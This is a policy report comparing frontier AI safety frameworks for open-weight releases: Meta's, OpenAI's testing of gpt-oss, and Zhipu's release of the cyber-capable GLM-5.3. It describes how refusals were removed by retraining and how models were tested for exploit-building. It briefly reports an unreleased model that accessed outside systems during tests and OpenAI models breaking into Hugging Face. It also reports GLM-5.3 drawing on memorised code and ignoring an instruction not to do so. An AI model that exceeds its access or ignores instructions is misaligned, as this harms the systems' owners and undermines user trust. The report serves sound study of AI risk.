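Many frameworks start with a list of worrying skills, but Meta (2025) started with the disasters it wanted to prevent, which it called catastrophic outcomes. One was an AI system completing an entire break-in to a fully patched corporate network without human help. For each outcome, Meta described threat scenarios, or ways an attacker might cause it, and worked out which skills a model would need for them. It then tested for those skills. Training continued if the model lacked them, and otherwise Meta looked more closely at whether it could carry out the scenario.

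Meta took this approach because it held that a skill is not dangerous in itself. A model may know a great deal of biology and still leave an attacker without the materials or laboratory experience to make a weapon. Judging the model on its knowledge alone would hold back a useful model for little gain in safety. But the approach leaves more to judgment, because someone has to decide how much closer the model brings an attacker to a harmful outcome. Meta admitted that the science of testing could not yet quantify this, and left the decision to senior staff advised by experts.

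Meta's assessment put a model in one of three tiers. A model was critical if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, meaning that the scenario would not happen without that model, and if Meta could not mitigate the risk in the planned deployment. Meta would then stop development. A model was high risk if it gave significant help towards a scenario but did not enable anyone to complete it. Meta would not release such a model until it had reduced the risk to moderate. A model that gave no significant help was moderate risk, and Meta could release it.

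The word "uniquely" made the critical tier very hard to reach. If a Meta model could break into that fully patched network, but another company had already published a model that could do the same, the attack could happen without Meta's model, so Meta's model would not be critical. Under a literal reading of the framework, it would not be high risk either, because that tier covered models that help with a scenario without enabling it. Meta's staff would presumably not have called such a model moderate, but the tier definitions allowed them to.

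Meta could also move a model out of the critical tier. After pausing development, it would look for other barriers between the attacker and the disaster. If it found any, it would add them to the framework as new scenarios and rate the model again, possibly as high risk rather than critical. This is reasonable if the original scenario left out a difficult step, but it also means that Meta could change its criteria after seeing how the model was rated.

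Meta's framework covered open weights under the name "full release". Meta promised that its tests would account for the planned form of release and for tools and supporting software that an attacker might add to the model. But it did not describe a test in which its own staff retrained the model as an attacker would, and several of the mitigations it listed, such as filtering misuse and blocking certain countries, work only while Meta runs the model.

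Meta argued in the same document that publishing weights lets outside experts examine a model and helps Meta improve its own risk assessment. It said it intended to continue releasing models openly. For models below the critical tier, it would weigh benefits against risks when deciding how to develop and release them. It conceded that benefits are hard to measure and that some subjectivity is unavoidable. It did not explain how large a benefit would justify how large a risk, so the section on benefits gives outsiders little help in predicting its decisions.

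### What Meta changed in 2026

On 7 April 2026, the day before it launched Muse Spark, Meta replaced the document with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The new version added loss of control over an AI system to the existing risks from cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. It also changed the tiers.

| Tier | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and Meta can't mitigate the risk in the planned deployment. Stop development. | Continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta can't mitigate the risk. Develop only if catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels, and deploy only after reducing the risk to moderate or lower. |
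| High | The model gives significant help towards a scenario but doesn't enable it. Do not release, and reduce the risk to moderate. | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario. Deploy only after reducing the risk to moderate or lower. |
| Moderate | The model gives no significant help. Release. | The model could not substantially contribute to a scenario. Deploy. |

The new labels are softer. For the critical tier, "Stop" became "Develop with Mitigations", and for the high tier, "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations". The high tier changed less than its label did, because Meta could already release a high-risk model in 2025 once it had reduced the risk. The critical tier changed more, because Meta no longer promises to stop work on a critical-risk model and can continue under conditions that it judges for itself.

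Meta also made the upper tiers easier to reach. A model "substantially contributes" to a scenario if it is a material factor in the outcome, even if other models would have helped the attacker just as much. The cyber outcomes are broader too. In 2025 they covered attacks on networks with the best available protection, and in 2026 they covered attacks on networks with protection typical of their kind. More models should therefore count as high risk, though Meta has more ways to go ahead with them.

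Meta's new framework is clearly stricter about weight releases than its old one. Meta rates a model for a particular deployment, so the same model can be acceptable as a service but too dangerous to publish. When it checks a closed model's safeguards, it assumes an attacker who can try clever prompts. For an open-weight release, it assumes the attacker can also continue training the model. If Meta is considering publishing the weights, it promises to train the model in the dangerous subject to estimate the most it could do.

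For cyberattacks, for example, Meta starts with simple hacking exercises, each with a single target and few defences. The model gets ten attempts at each exercise and succeeds if any attempt works. Meta rates the model moderate risk or lower if it succeeds at less than 75 per cent of the exercises in every category. If the model reaches 75 per cent in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high risk and will not deploy it before running harder tests. The model stays high risk if, for instance, it breaks into a realistic corporate network of several machines without setting off the standard alarms, or produces a working attack on a critical flaw in popular software.

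Meta names Cybench as one source of its simple exercises, and Mistral reports that Mistral Large 4 scored 93 per cent on that benchmark. If Mistral tested the model under comparable conditions, Meta's rules would have required the harder tests before the release of a model like it. Mistral may have run such tests privately, but it has published no rule that required them.

Meta is less convincing on biological weapons. Its main safeguards there are refusals, either trained into the model or added by separate systems. In its example of an acceptable standard, the model must give safe answers to at least 80 per cent of a set of dangerous biology questions, and to at least 40 per cent when testers use typical methods of getting around refusals. Meta says it may demand more when the deployment is riskier. Neither figure means much for a downloadable model. If Meta applies its own assumption about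 attackers who retrain the model, refusals alone should never be enough to move an open-weight model from high to moderate risk. Meta would need a safeguard that survives retraining, or it would have to withhold the weights.

The new version also addressed developers that trail the leaders. Meta's 2025 glossary had defined frontier AI as models that "exceed" the most advanced ones, which was narrower than the Seoul wording and would have left out a model that only equalled them. The 2026 definition includes any model trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, and any model that is probably as capable as one Meta had previously judged able to contribute substantially to a catastrophe without safeguards. A model several months behind the best can therefore still be covered. Muse Glimmer, which Nolan (2026) described as designed to run on a laptop, may well fall outside the definition,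 but a large model like Muse Spark Open is harder to exclude.

Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) confirmed that the standards apply to open models, models behind an API and closed models. Meta also began publishing a report on each frontier model. The first, the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, found the remaining risks acceptable for deployment within Meta AI, the company's own assistant. That finding does not apply to a published version of the model, and the framework requires Meta to update a report when a model moves from closed deployment to open release. Under the same rule, a report on Muse Spark Open would show whether the testers had retrained the model and, if so, how much its abilities rose.

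The 2026 text still presents transparency as a benefit of sharing weights, but the matching passage omits Meta's earlier statement that it intends to continue releasing models openly. Meta can now keep a model closed without contradicting that passage.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI published its tests eight months before Meta promised similar ones. Its Preparedness Framework tracks models' abilities in biology and chemistry, cyberattack, and AI self-improvement, and sets two thresholds for each. According to the text METR quotes, a model reaches the High threshold when it significantly increases existing ways of causing severe harm, and the Critical threshold when it creates a new, unprecedented one. OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, and a Critical model needs safeguards even during development.

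gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models that OpenAI wanted to publish in August 2025, did not reach High in any category as it stood. In OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company accepted that this was not enough, because determined attackers could retrain a published model. So it asked whether an attacker could bring the model up to High in biology or cyberattack, and whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models in general.

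Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), who described the experiment in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, noted that developers of recent open models, such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, had estimated harm by measuring how often the models refused unsafe requests. This tests the model as released, but an attacker could use a modified version.

The researchers therefore acted as an attacker with technical skill, good training software and more than a million dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. First they rewarded the model for answering unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero with little loss of ability elsewhere. Then they trained it further in each dangerous field. For biology, they used specialist questions and taught the model to search the web more effectively. For cyberattack,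 they used competition-style hacking exercises. Throughout, they used OpenAI's own training methods, which most attackers could not match.

The retrained model did worse overall than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below High in both fields. In biology, it beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four internal tests and scored lower on the other three. It answered written questions very well but was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, ran four more tests, on which the retrained model averaged about the same as o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek's R1 with web access.

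OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High even after this training. The company then published the weights. Wallace and colleagues wrote that their findings contributed to the decision to publish, along with other evidence.

The experiment is a much better guide to the risk than a refusal rate, but it has limits. OpenAI designed and ran the test itself, on a model that it wanted to publish. It asked outside experts to comment on the method, and the model card lists which of their recommendations it adopted and which it did not. The results also reflect what an attacker could do in 2025. The published weights stay available as training methods improve and computing gets cheaper, so the margin below High may shrink. OpenAI left self-improvement out of the test because the model was far from High in that area.

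One result weakens the case for making open-weight models safe by filtering their training data. OpenAI removed some hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved its use of several biological datasets, but the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which has similar general ability and was trained without that reduction. The research cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* was more encouraging, but halving some datasets is a much milder step than leaving out dangerous material altogether.

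OpenAI could publish gpt-oss because it was some way behind the company's best models. The method would give a different answer for a model at the High threshold, because OpenAI can't apply its usual safeguards, such as monitoring accounts and filtering answers, to a model that others have downloaded. A model that is safe only with those safeguards would therefore be unsafe to release. OpenAI now depends on them a good deal. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, the company described monitoring its frontier models in most settings, both internally and externally, and relying more on system-level controls as models reach more people.

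OpenAI's rules may also have changed since the gpt-oss release. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported on 19 August that the company was preparing another version of its framework after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during internal tests.

The table sets Meta's two frameworks beside OpenAI's handling of gpt-oss.

| Question | Meta, February 2025 | Meta, April 2026 | OpenAI, gpt-oss, August 2025 |
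|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover open weights? | Yes, as "full release" | Yes, as "open release" | Yes, in the model card |
| Is the test stricter than for a service? | Tests take the planned release into account | Yes, it assumes attackers who can retrain the model | Yes, with extra tests for retraining |
| Does the company test an altered model? | With added tools, but no stated retraining | Yes, after training in the dangerous subject | Yes, after training in biology and cyberattack |
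| What stops the release? | High risk, until Meta reduces it to moderate | High or critical risk, unless Meta reduces it to moderate or lower | High capability, unless safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk |

### The other companies' frameworks

METR breaks the frameworks down into nine common elements. None of the nine is about releasing weights on purpose, but some of them affect it directly. If a company has set no threshold, it has no defined limit that a release could exceed. It will also probably not discover what a model could do after retraining unless it tries to draw out the model's full abilities. The table shows four of these elements for the signatories other than Meta and OpenAI that have published both a framework and a model's weights. It reflects the frameworks as METR found them in December 2025.

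| Company | Thresholds for dangerous abilities | Conditions for halting deployment | Tests meant to draw out full abilities | Set times for testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Naver | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| NVIDIA | No | No | No | No |
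| Cohere | No | No | No | No |

Google DeepMind's thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, mark the point at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigation. Google defines the levels by what a model can do, so a model reaches the same level whether or not its weights are published. Publishing them does limit which safeguards Google could still use. Google has partly avoided this problem by keeping its strongest models closed.

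Microsoft rates a model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in each dangerous field. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model is low risk if it "does not respond" to requests about attacks or responds only with information that is already public. This definition suits a hosted model, but a downloadable model that refuses may answer after a few hours of retraining. Microsoft also promises tests that draw out a model's full abilities, which would fix this weakness if they include removing the refusals.

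G42's list of dangerous abilities covers biological threats and offensive cyber operations. A model crosses one of its thresholds if it enables someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon. G42 faces an unusual difficulty in assessing K2 Think, because some of the model's abilities came from Alibaba, which never signed the Seoul commitments.

Amazon published its framework when its main models were closed. The framework commits the development team to applying "appropriate safeguards" to a model that crosses one of its critical thresholds. Since releasing Ergo on 1 December 2026, Amazon has had to apply that commitment to weights that anyone can download. METR found that Amazon's framework includes conditions for halting deployment, so it at least allows Amazon to withhold a model.

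xAI relies more than most on numerical test scores. METR quotes it as describing thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize", which leaves the company free not to use them. METR did not find a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities. A test score from a model that holds back or refuses can look reassuringly low, and for open weights that is the wrong score to rely on. xAI's published model, Grok 2.5, was an old one by the time its weights came out, so less turned on the answer.

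Naver's framework covers loss of control and misuse, including biochemical weapons. It includes conditions for halting deployment but lacks the capability thresholds that METR looked for in each framework, so an outsider would find it hard to predict when Naver would halt a deployment.

NVIDIA and Cohere are the most worrying cases, since both have published the weights of their best models. NVIDIA's framework covers severe dangers such as cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, and METR found that it includes conditions for halting a model's development. But it bases a model's risk category partly on the "intended use case", which makes sense for a product sold to a known customer. Once the weights are public, someone can download a model meant for writing software and use it to attack a hospital, whatever NVIDIA intended.

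Cohere's framework deals mostly with dangers other than the severe risks for which the signatories agreed to set thresholds. It lists malware, child sexual exploitation, and outputs that lead to illegal discrimination or contain insecure code, which are real problems for a company that sells AI to banks. Cohere can argue that its models are less capable than the leading ones and so aren't frontier AI. That might explain why it has set no threshold, though it takes little effort to write one down before a company needs it.

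The Future of Life Institute found that by June 2026 Google DeepMind and xAI had both published fuller versions of their frameworks than the ones METR compared. Anthropic and Magic, the other two signatories with frameworks, have published no weights.

### Marginal risk

OpenAI asked whether a retrained version of gpt-oss would reach High. It also asked how much the model would add to the open models that attackers could already download, which is its marginal risk.

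OpenAI gave this comparison more weight than it had in earlier releases. It compared the retrained gpt-oss with three open models, DeepSeek's R1, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking, and on most of the biology tests at least one of them already scored close to it. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability without significantly advancing what was available. They had not retrained the other three models, so if anything the comparison overstated how much gpt-oss would add.

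All three rival models came from companies that never signed the Seoul pledge. OpenAI, a signatory, therefore judged its own release partly by what non-signatories had already done, though gpt-oss had also stayed below OpenAI's threshold. If a company's threshold depended entirely on marginal risk, each new release by a competitor could make the company's own next release easier to approve.

Suppose an amateur using ordinary tools has a 2 per cent chance of breaking into a well-defended company. Three developers then publish models in turn, each more capable than the last. Each developer has promised not to publish weights that raise the amateur's chance by ten percentage points or more.

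| Release | Amateur's chance of success | Increase over the best model already available | Increase over ordinary tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| First developer | 10% | 8 points | 8 points |
| Second developer | 18% | 8 points | 16 points |
| Third developer | 26% | 8 points | 24 points |

If the developers measure the increase over the best model already available, all three can publish without breaking their commitments, even though the amateur ends up thirteen times as likely to succeed as at the start. If they measure it over ordinary tools, only the first can publish.

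Marginal risk is still the right thing to consider in some cases. If the second developer's model gave the amateur the same 10 per cent as the first, withholding it would protect hardly anyone, and honest users would lose a model they might prefer. K2 Think is a real example, because G42 and its partner made it by further training a model that was already public, so its release added only whatever risk came from that training.

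The argument depends on what counts as already available. A model behind a monitored account is less available than one that can be downloaded. A very large open model is also less available than a small one with the same dangerous skill, because few attackers have the hardware to run it. A company that compares only test scores would miss both differences.

A developer can avoid a steadily shifting baseline by choosing a fixed one. OpenAI defines High capability in biology by how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind measures one of its weapons thresholds against a world without generative AI. A new release by DeepSeek or Moonshot AI changes neither baseline.

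Meta changed how it accounts for other companies' open models between its two frameworks. In 2025, it listed an outcome only if nobody could bring it about "with existing tools and resources". Another company's open model is an existing tool, so once such a model made an outcome possible, that outcome no longer met the criterion. Meta had reserved the right to remove outcomes that stopped meeting its criteria. The 2026 framework specifies that the comparison is with existing tools but without access to general-purpose AI, so a competitor's release can no longer take an outcome off Meta's list.

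Meta's decisions still depend partly on comparisons with other models. The company assigns each new model to a group of comparable ones, including other companies' models, and uses the group to predict risks and choose tests. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported in April that Meta wanted to ensure its open versions "don't add new levels of safety risk". If that is accurate, Meta still considered marginal risk alongside the fixed baseline.

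### Clauses that react to competitors

When a company assesses marginal risk, a competitor's release can affect how dangerous the company judges its own model to be. Some companies also account for competitors in their rules for responding to a dangerous model.

When OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it added that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the update singled out this line. According to The Decoder, OpenAI set the condition that the overall level of risk must not increase.

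Google's condition of February 2025 was looser, because Google could cite either a dangerous release or a competitor's failure to adopt similar protocols. Neither of Meta's two frameworks contains such a clause. The closest statement in the 2026 version is that Meta may re-evaluate its mitigations as "industry practices evolve", which allows Meta to weaken them if competitors weaken theirs but doesn't commit it to doing so.

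OpenAI's clause applies to "another frontier AI developer", which would include companies that never signed the Seoul pledge. An open-weight release is the most obvious way to trigger it. If a developer publishes a model with High cyber skills, anyone can remove its refusals, and there is no account monitoring as a backup. Those protections would be hard to call comparable to the safeguards on a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI could then argue that strict filters on its own service had become pointless because attackers would use the other model.

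This argument has some merit. Filters also block legitimate security researchers, so a company that keeps them after they have stopped protecting anyone hinders those researchers for no benefit. OpenAI was also more open than a company that quietly lowered its standards would have been. The condition on overall risk rules out the crudest use of the clause, dropping safeguards simply because a competitor has none.

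But the condition is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI decides whether overall risk has increased. It has a commercial interest in the answer, and the question is difficult even for someone without one. Even when an unsafe model can be downloaded, a hosted model that is cheaper or easier to use can help attackers who could not have run the downloaded one. Relaxed requirements would probably also last longer after an open-weight release than after a closed one. If a competitor releases a closed model without safeguards, it can add them a week later, and OpenAI could then restore its own requirements. An unsafe open-weight model remains available, so OpenAI would never have to conclude that the reason for relaxing them had gone away.

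The Seoul pledge contains no such exception, although signatories may revise their approaches if they explain why. A company that used such an exception could therefore say it was following its published framework, and critics could reply that the framework departed from the pledge it was meant to carry out.

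## What did Zhipu do when GLM-5.3 proved strong at cyberattack?

Zhipu AI held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for about two weeks in August 2026, saying the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it needed more testing and stronger safeguards. It then published the weights. Zhipu had signed the Seoul pledge but never published the framework it promised, so the public could not tell which test result would have led it to keep the weights private.

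### Warnings from the previous model

Zhipu had reason to expect that GLM-5.3 would be strong at cyberattack. It released the weights of the previous model, GLM-5.2, on 16 June 2026, and CAISI, the US government's testing centre, finished assessing it on 8 July. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release, with cyber skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found it the most cyber-capable open-weight model it had tested.

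The safeguards were weak. SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 cyberattack and biology tasks that could serve good or bad ends, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber tests on it.

That July, Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, argued in an internal memo seen by Bloomberg that the most advanced AI should stay broadly accessible. He wrote that real safety comes from participation, sharing and oversight by many people, not from technological barriers. Popa (2026), in *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*, summarised this view as the reverse of the usual security logic.

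Outside researchers can examine an open model, as Meta has also argued, but they can't oversee the people who run it. Tang may also have had his own government in mind, since Reuters had just reported that Beijing was considering limits on overseas access to China's most advanced open models.

### The August launch

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on Friday 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported a two-week delay, during which Zhipu would test and strengthen its controls and give selected security partners access in controlled environments. Other customers could use the model through Zhipu's API by 18 August. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that the company would reserve its most sensitive cyber functions for verified users under a "trusted access" programme.

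Gabriel Wagner, who studies AI governance at Concordia AI in Beijing, told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying a weight release before. He saw Zhipu's delay as a sign that Chinese developers were getting better at managing the risks of open weights.

According to Zhipu's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the model was built from the same base model as GLM-5.2, so every improvement came from post-training, the further training that shapes a model's skills after it has learned from a large body of text. As Zhipu scaled this up, cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". But according to Axios, Zhipu had sought some of that capability by letting the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments so that it would get better at finding flaws. A company that trains a model this way has good reason to test for attack skills during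 training, which the Seoul signatories promised to do "as appropriate".

The table shows some of the scores in the model card.

| Test | What it measures | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Finding known flaws, per cent | 84.5 | 77.2 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
| ExploitBench | Progress towards working attacks on real flaws, per cent | 54.4 | 24.4 | 78.0 | 76.5 |
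| ExploitGym | Attack-development tasks solved in six hours, out of 869 | 130 | 39 | 247 | 293 |

Zhipu ran these tests itself, and nobody had verified the results when GLM-5.3 launched. The model card lists the Anthropic scores under Fable 5, while Baptista and Chen gave the same scores for Mythos 5, a version of Fable 5 without its cyber safeguards. It is therefore unclear whether safeguards lowered the Anthropic scores.

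By Zhipu's figures, GLM-5.3 matched the leading closed models at finding known flaws but was well behind them at turning flaws into attacks. Finding flaws didn't set it apart from other Chinese models, since DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 83.3 on CyberGym. GLM-5.3 improved more at building attacks, where it more than doubled its predecessor's results.

Zhipu presented all this as good news for defenders. Tang described the model as "ready for cyber defense", according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. The company also opened a public register of security flaws and said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 of them. noze's *GLM-5.3*, an analysis on an Italian technology site, was more cautious about that number. Clouditera, a security company, had submitted 56 per cent of the 2,436 findings on the register on 18 August, and two university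 laboratories and another security firm had submitted most of the rest. The total therefore reflects the work of several organisations and doesn't show what the model can do on its own.

Judging by the register, two weeks was also a short head start for defenders. Zhipu had disclosed only 53 of the findings by 18 August. The other 2,383 were under embargo, which normally means researchers keep a flaw's details private while the software's maintainers fix it. Many of those flaws were probably still open when the weights came out, and an attacker with the same model could look for them. In April, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, its first model with comparable skills, and restricted it to vetted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

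### What the safeguards and the licence could do

Zhipu told Reuters that it had added several layers of protection. It would screen risky requests, monitor the model's work and train the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the trained refusals are built into the weights. Under the "trusted access" programme, Zhipu can ask for verification only from people who use its own service. Zhipu admitted at launch, in a post on X, that it could not control how people used or modified the model once the weights were public.

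Zhipu published the weights after the delay, under a licence that lets people run, deploy and retrain the model. The licence adds one condition, which a later noze article examined. It applies to companies that sell access to AI models in a way that gives customers real control over them, if the company and its affiliates have had revenue above $10 billion over any twelve consecutive months. These companies must pass a Zhipu security review before any commercial use of the model. Zhipu decides what the review covers and how to conduct it. The licence exempts some products for end users.

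The condition could be useful because a review could lead the largest cloud companies to watch for abuse. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, so most people will use a copy on somebody else's servers. But the largest cloud companies probably have the best security teams already, and smaller hosts can sell access to the same model without any review. The review also doesn't cover an attacker who rents a server and runs a private copy. The review does give Zhipu some bargaining power over the cloud companies, which may have been part of its purpose.

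The model's Hugging Face page has shown more than 410,000 downloads in a month, though some will be repeats. It has also listed 37 compressed versions, which generally need less memory.

### What outside testers found

In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI found that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model released up to then and estimated that it was about four months behind the best American models. Kumari (2026) reported in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that CAISI based the estimate on an aggregate of its cyber benchmarks and that the American models included some available only to vetted users. GLM-5.3 may therefore have been less than four months behind the best models that anyone could use.

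Twelve days later, Anthropic published its own tests. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) argued in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with skills like those of Mythos Preview had now reached the public. One test used ExploitBench, which contains real flaws in the part of Google Chrome that runs web pages' code. GLM-5.3 built a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts (12 per cent), and Mythos Preview in 56 (14 per cent). The gap is too small to show that either model is better.

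This result is compatible with the ExploitBench scores that Zhipu published, on which GLM-5.3 was far behind Anthropic's model. Zhipu compared GLM-5.3 with a newer Anthropic model and counted partial progress, while Fasano and colleagues compared it with the April model and counted complete attacks. Matching an April model in August also fits CAISI's estimate of a four-month gap.

Anthropic also has a private benchmark in which a model tries to take control of a running program. According to Kumari, GLM-5.3 fully succeeded on only 4 of 100 randomly chosen tasks. GLM-5.2 fully succeeded on none. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reported 6 per cent for Mythos and zero for two other open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

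In another experiment, GLM-5.3 worked over the course of a day with less than an hour of direction from a researcher. It found previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read files on the computer of someone who visited a malicious page. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer. The researcher's skill may have mattered more than the short time would imply, since an expert knows where to direct a model and can tell when it has gone wrong.

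GLM-5.3's safeguards did not survive publication, as Fasano and colleagues and other testers found.

Anthropic competes with Zhipu, sells only closed models and was considering a stock market listing when it published these results. It benefits if customers and governments come to see open weights as dangerous. Tom's Hardware made this point and added that part of the finding was unsurprising because people often modify open-weight models. It also noted that running a modified GLM-5.3 at a useful speed takes enormous computing power. That would stop many amateurs, though probably not a well-funded criminal group. Anthropic's private benchmark deserves the most caution because outsiders can't check it. However, its capability results broadly matched those of CAISI, which does not sell models.

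Another check came in late October from the security research company Irregular, which ran the published model through 13 simulated attacks, each requiring several dependent steps across a network. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), GLM-5.3 refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, though The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* noted that the two sets of tests were not identical.

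Irregular also found a reason to distrust some cyber scores. It had planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs it examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the code. A model that remembers the original code can spot what has changed without being good at finding flaws. Irregular had seen closed models do this too. CyberGym uses known flaws, so memory could have helped every model in Zhipu's comparison, including GLM-5.3. Memory is a less likely explanation for the discovery of previously unknown browser flaws in Anthropic's experiment.

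In a separate test, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did. This matters for honest users, who may give the model access to their systems and expect it to stay within limits.

### How the release compares with the pledge

Zhipu did some of what the Seoul commitments call for. It assessed the model before publishing the weights and tried to strengthen its safeguards. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that Zhipu evaluated the model's safety with vetted security partners during the two weeks. That is more outside evaluation than the pledge strictly requires.

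Zhipu had published no threshold for cyber risk, and it gave few details about the two weeks. It told reporters that it would complete security assessments and strengthen its safeguards. The model card lists scores from sixteen benchmarks and even describes how Zhipu kept the model from cheating on CyberGym. But it contains no results from the safety evaluation, no limit that the model had to stay under and no finding that would have stopped the release. The launch coverage by Axios and by Baptista and Chen does not report any of these either.

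Before it had finished testing, Zhipu also announced roughly when it would publish the weights. This suggests that the company was deciding how to prepare for the release rather than whether to go ahead, although it could still have extended the delay or cancelled the release.

Other signatories' rules indicate what a threshold might have changed. Under its 2026 framework, Meta would not release an open-weight model that can produce a working attack on a critical flaw in popular software until the risk fell to moderate. Anthropic's browser experiment suggests that GLM-5.3 would probably have met that description, in which case two weeks of work on refusals would not have been enough to permit release under Meta's rules. Zhipu isn't bound by those rules and could have set a higher threshold, but it would have had to defend that threshold in public.

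As one defence, Zhipu could cite CAISI's estimate of a four-month lag to argue that GLM-5.3 did not match the most advanced models and so was not frontier AI under the pledge. The pledge's definition is loose enough to allow this argument, but making it would be awkward after Zhipu advertised a higher CyberGym score than Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

CAISI and Irregular both rated GLM-5.3 above every other open-weight model they had tested for cyber skills. This weakens another argument Zhipu could make, that the release added little to what attackers already had. The argument would be stronger if GLM-5.3 had only equalled Kimi K3. The closed models that were better at building attacks came with monitoring or access checks. GLM-5.3's base model had been public since June as part of GLM-5.2, but few attackers could have repeated Zhipu's post-training.

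Outsiders can show that Zhipu broke its promise to publish a framework, but not that it broke its promise to withhold models that are too dangerous.

### Zhipu's case for releasing it

Zhipu justified publishing the weights by arguing that restricted models leave too many defenders out. It wrote on X that "an open world cannot have only open attack surfaces" and also needs an open shield. It said that advanced defensive tools should be available to small security teams and open-source developers, not controlled by a few closed-model companies. It promised to audit selected open-source projects, give defenders access to the model and add code-auditing functions to its programming product, ZCode. Wagner compared the plan to Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gives vetted organisations access to Mythos, with the difference that Zhipu treated openness as an advantage.

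A recent case supports this argument. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face investigated with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 because leading American models had declined to help because of their guardrails. Strict safeguards on a closed model can block a victim's work as well as an attacker's.

But Zhipu could have delivered most of its promised help without publishing the weights. It could have scanned open-source projects and given verified defenders access through its own service, as it did during the two-week delay. Publication mainly helps defenders whose code can't leave their own machines and those who don't want to depend on Zhipu. Fasano and colleagues acknowledged that the model's skills could help defenders, but judged that the release significantly increased the capabilities available to attackers. Which effect is larger depends partly on whether defenders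 can fix flaws as fast as attackers can find them, which none of the tests measured.

Zhipu partly answered its later critics at launch, when it admitted that it would lose control of the weights. When Irregular's report came out in October, the company did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment, according to The Straits Times. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said that China's AI industry needed more safety testing and that he expected its leading laboratories to take corrective measures.

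### Later releases

Zhipu was less cautious with a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash. The model first appeared anonymously as "Ox Alpha" on platforms such as OpenRouter, which offer developers models from many companies. Zhipu then confirmed that the model was its own and published its weights under the MIT licence, which requires no security review. Flash has 320 billion parameters, fewer than half as many as the main model, so it needs less hardware.

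Anthropic also tested GLM-5.3-Flash. Given public information about two known flaws, the model combined them into a working attack after eight hours of work and 20 minutes of a researcher's attention. This would have cost $20.40 at Zhipu's prices. Because the flaws were already known, users who had updated their software were presumably safe, but many people install updates late.

Anthropic has asked governments to run independent safety tests on sufficiently capable models, including GLM-5.3's successors. One successor, GLM-5.4, already exists. Artificial Analysis and Amazon still used GLM-5.3 to represent Zhipu when they compared open-weight models in late November and on 1 December, so GLM-5.4 was probably too new to include or not yet available for download.

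## What limits have non-signatories set on their own weight releases?

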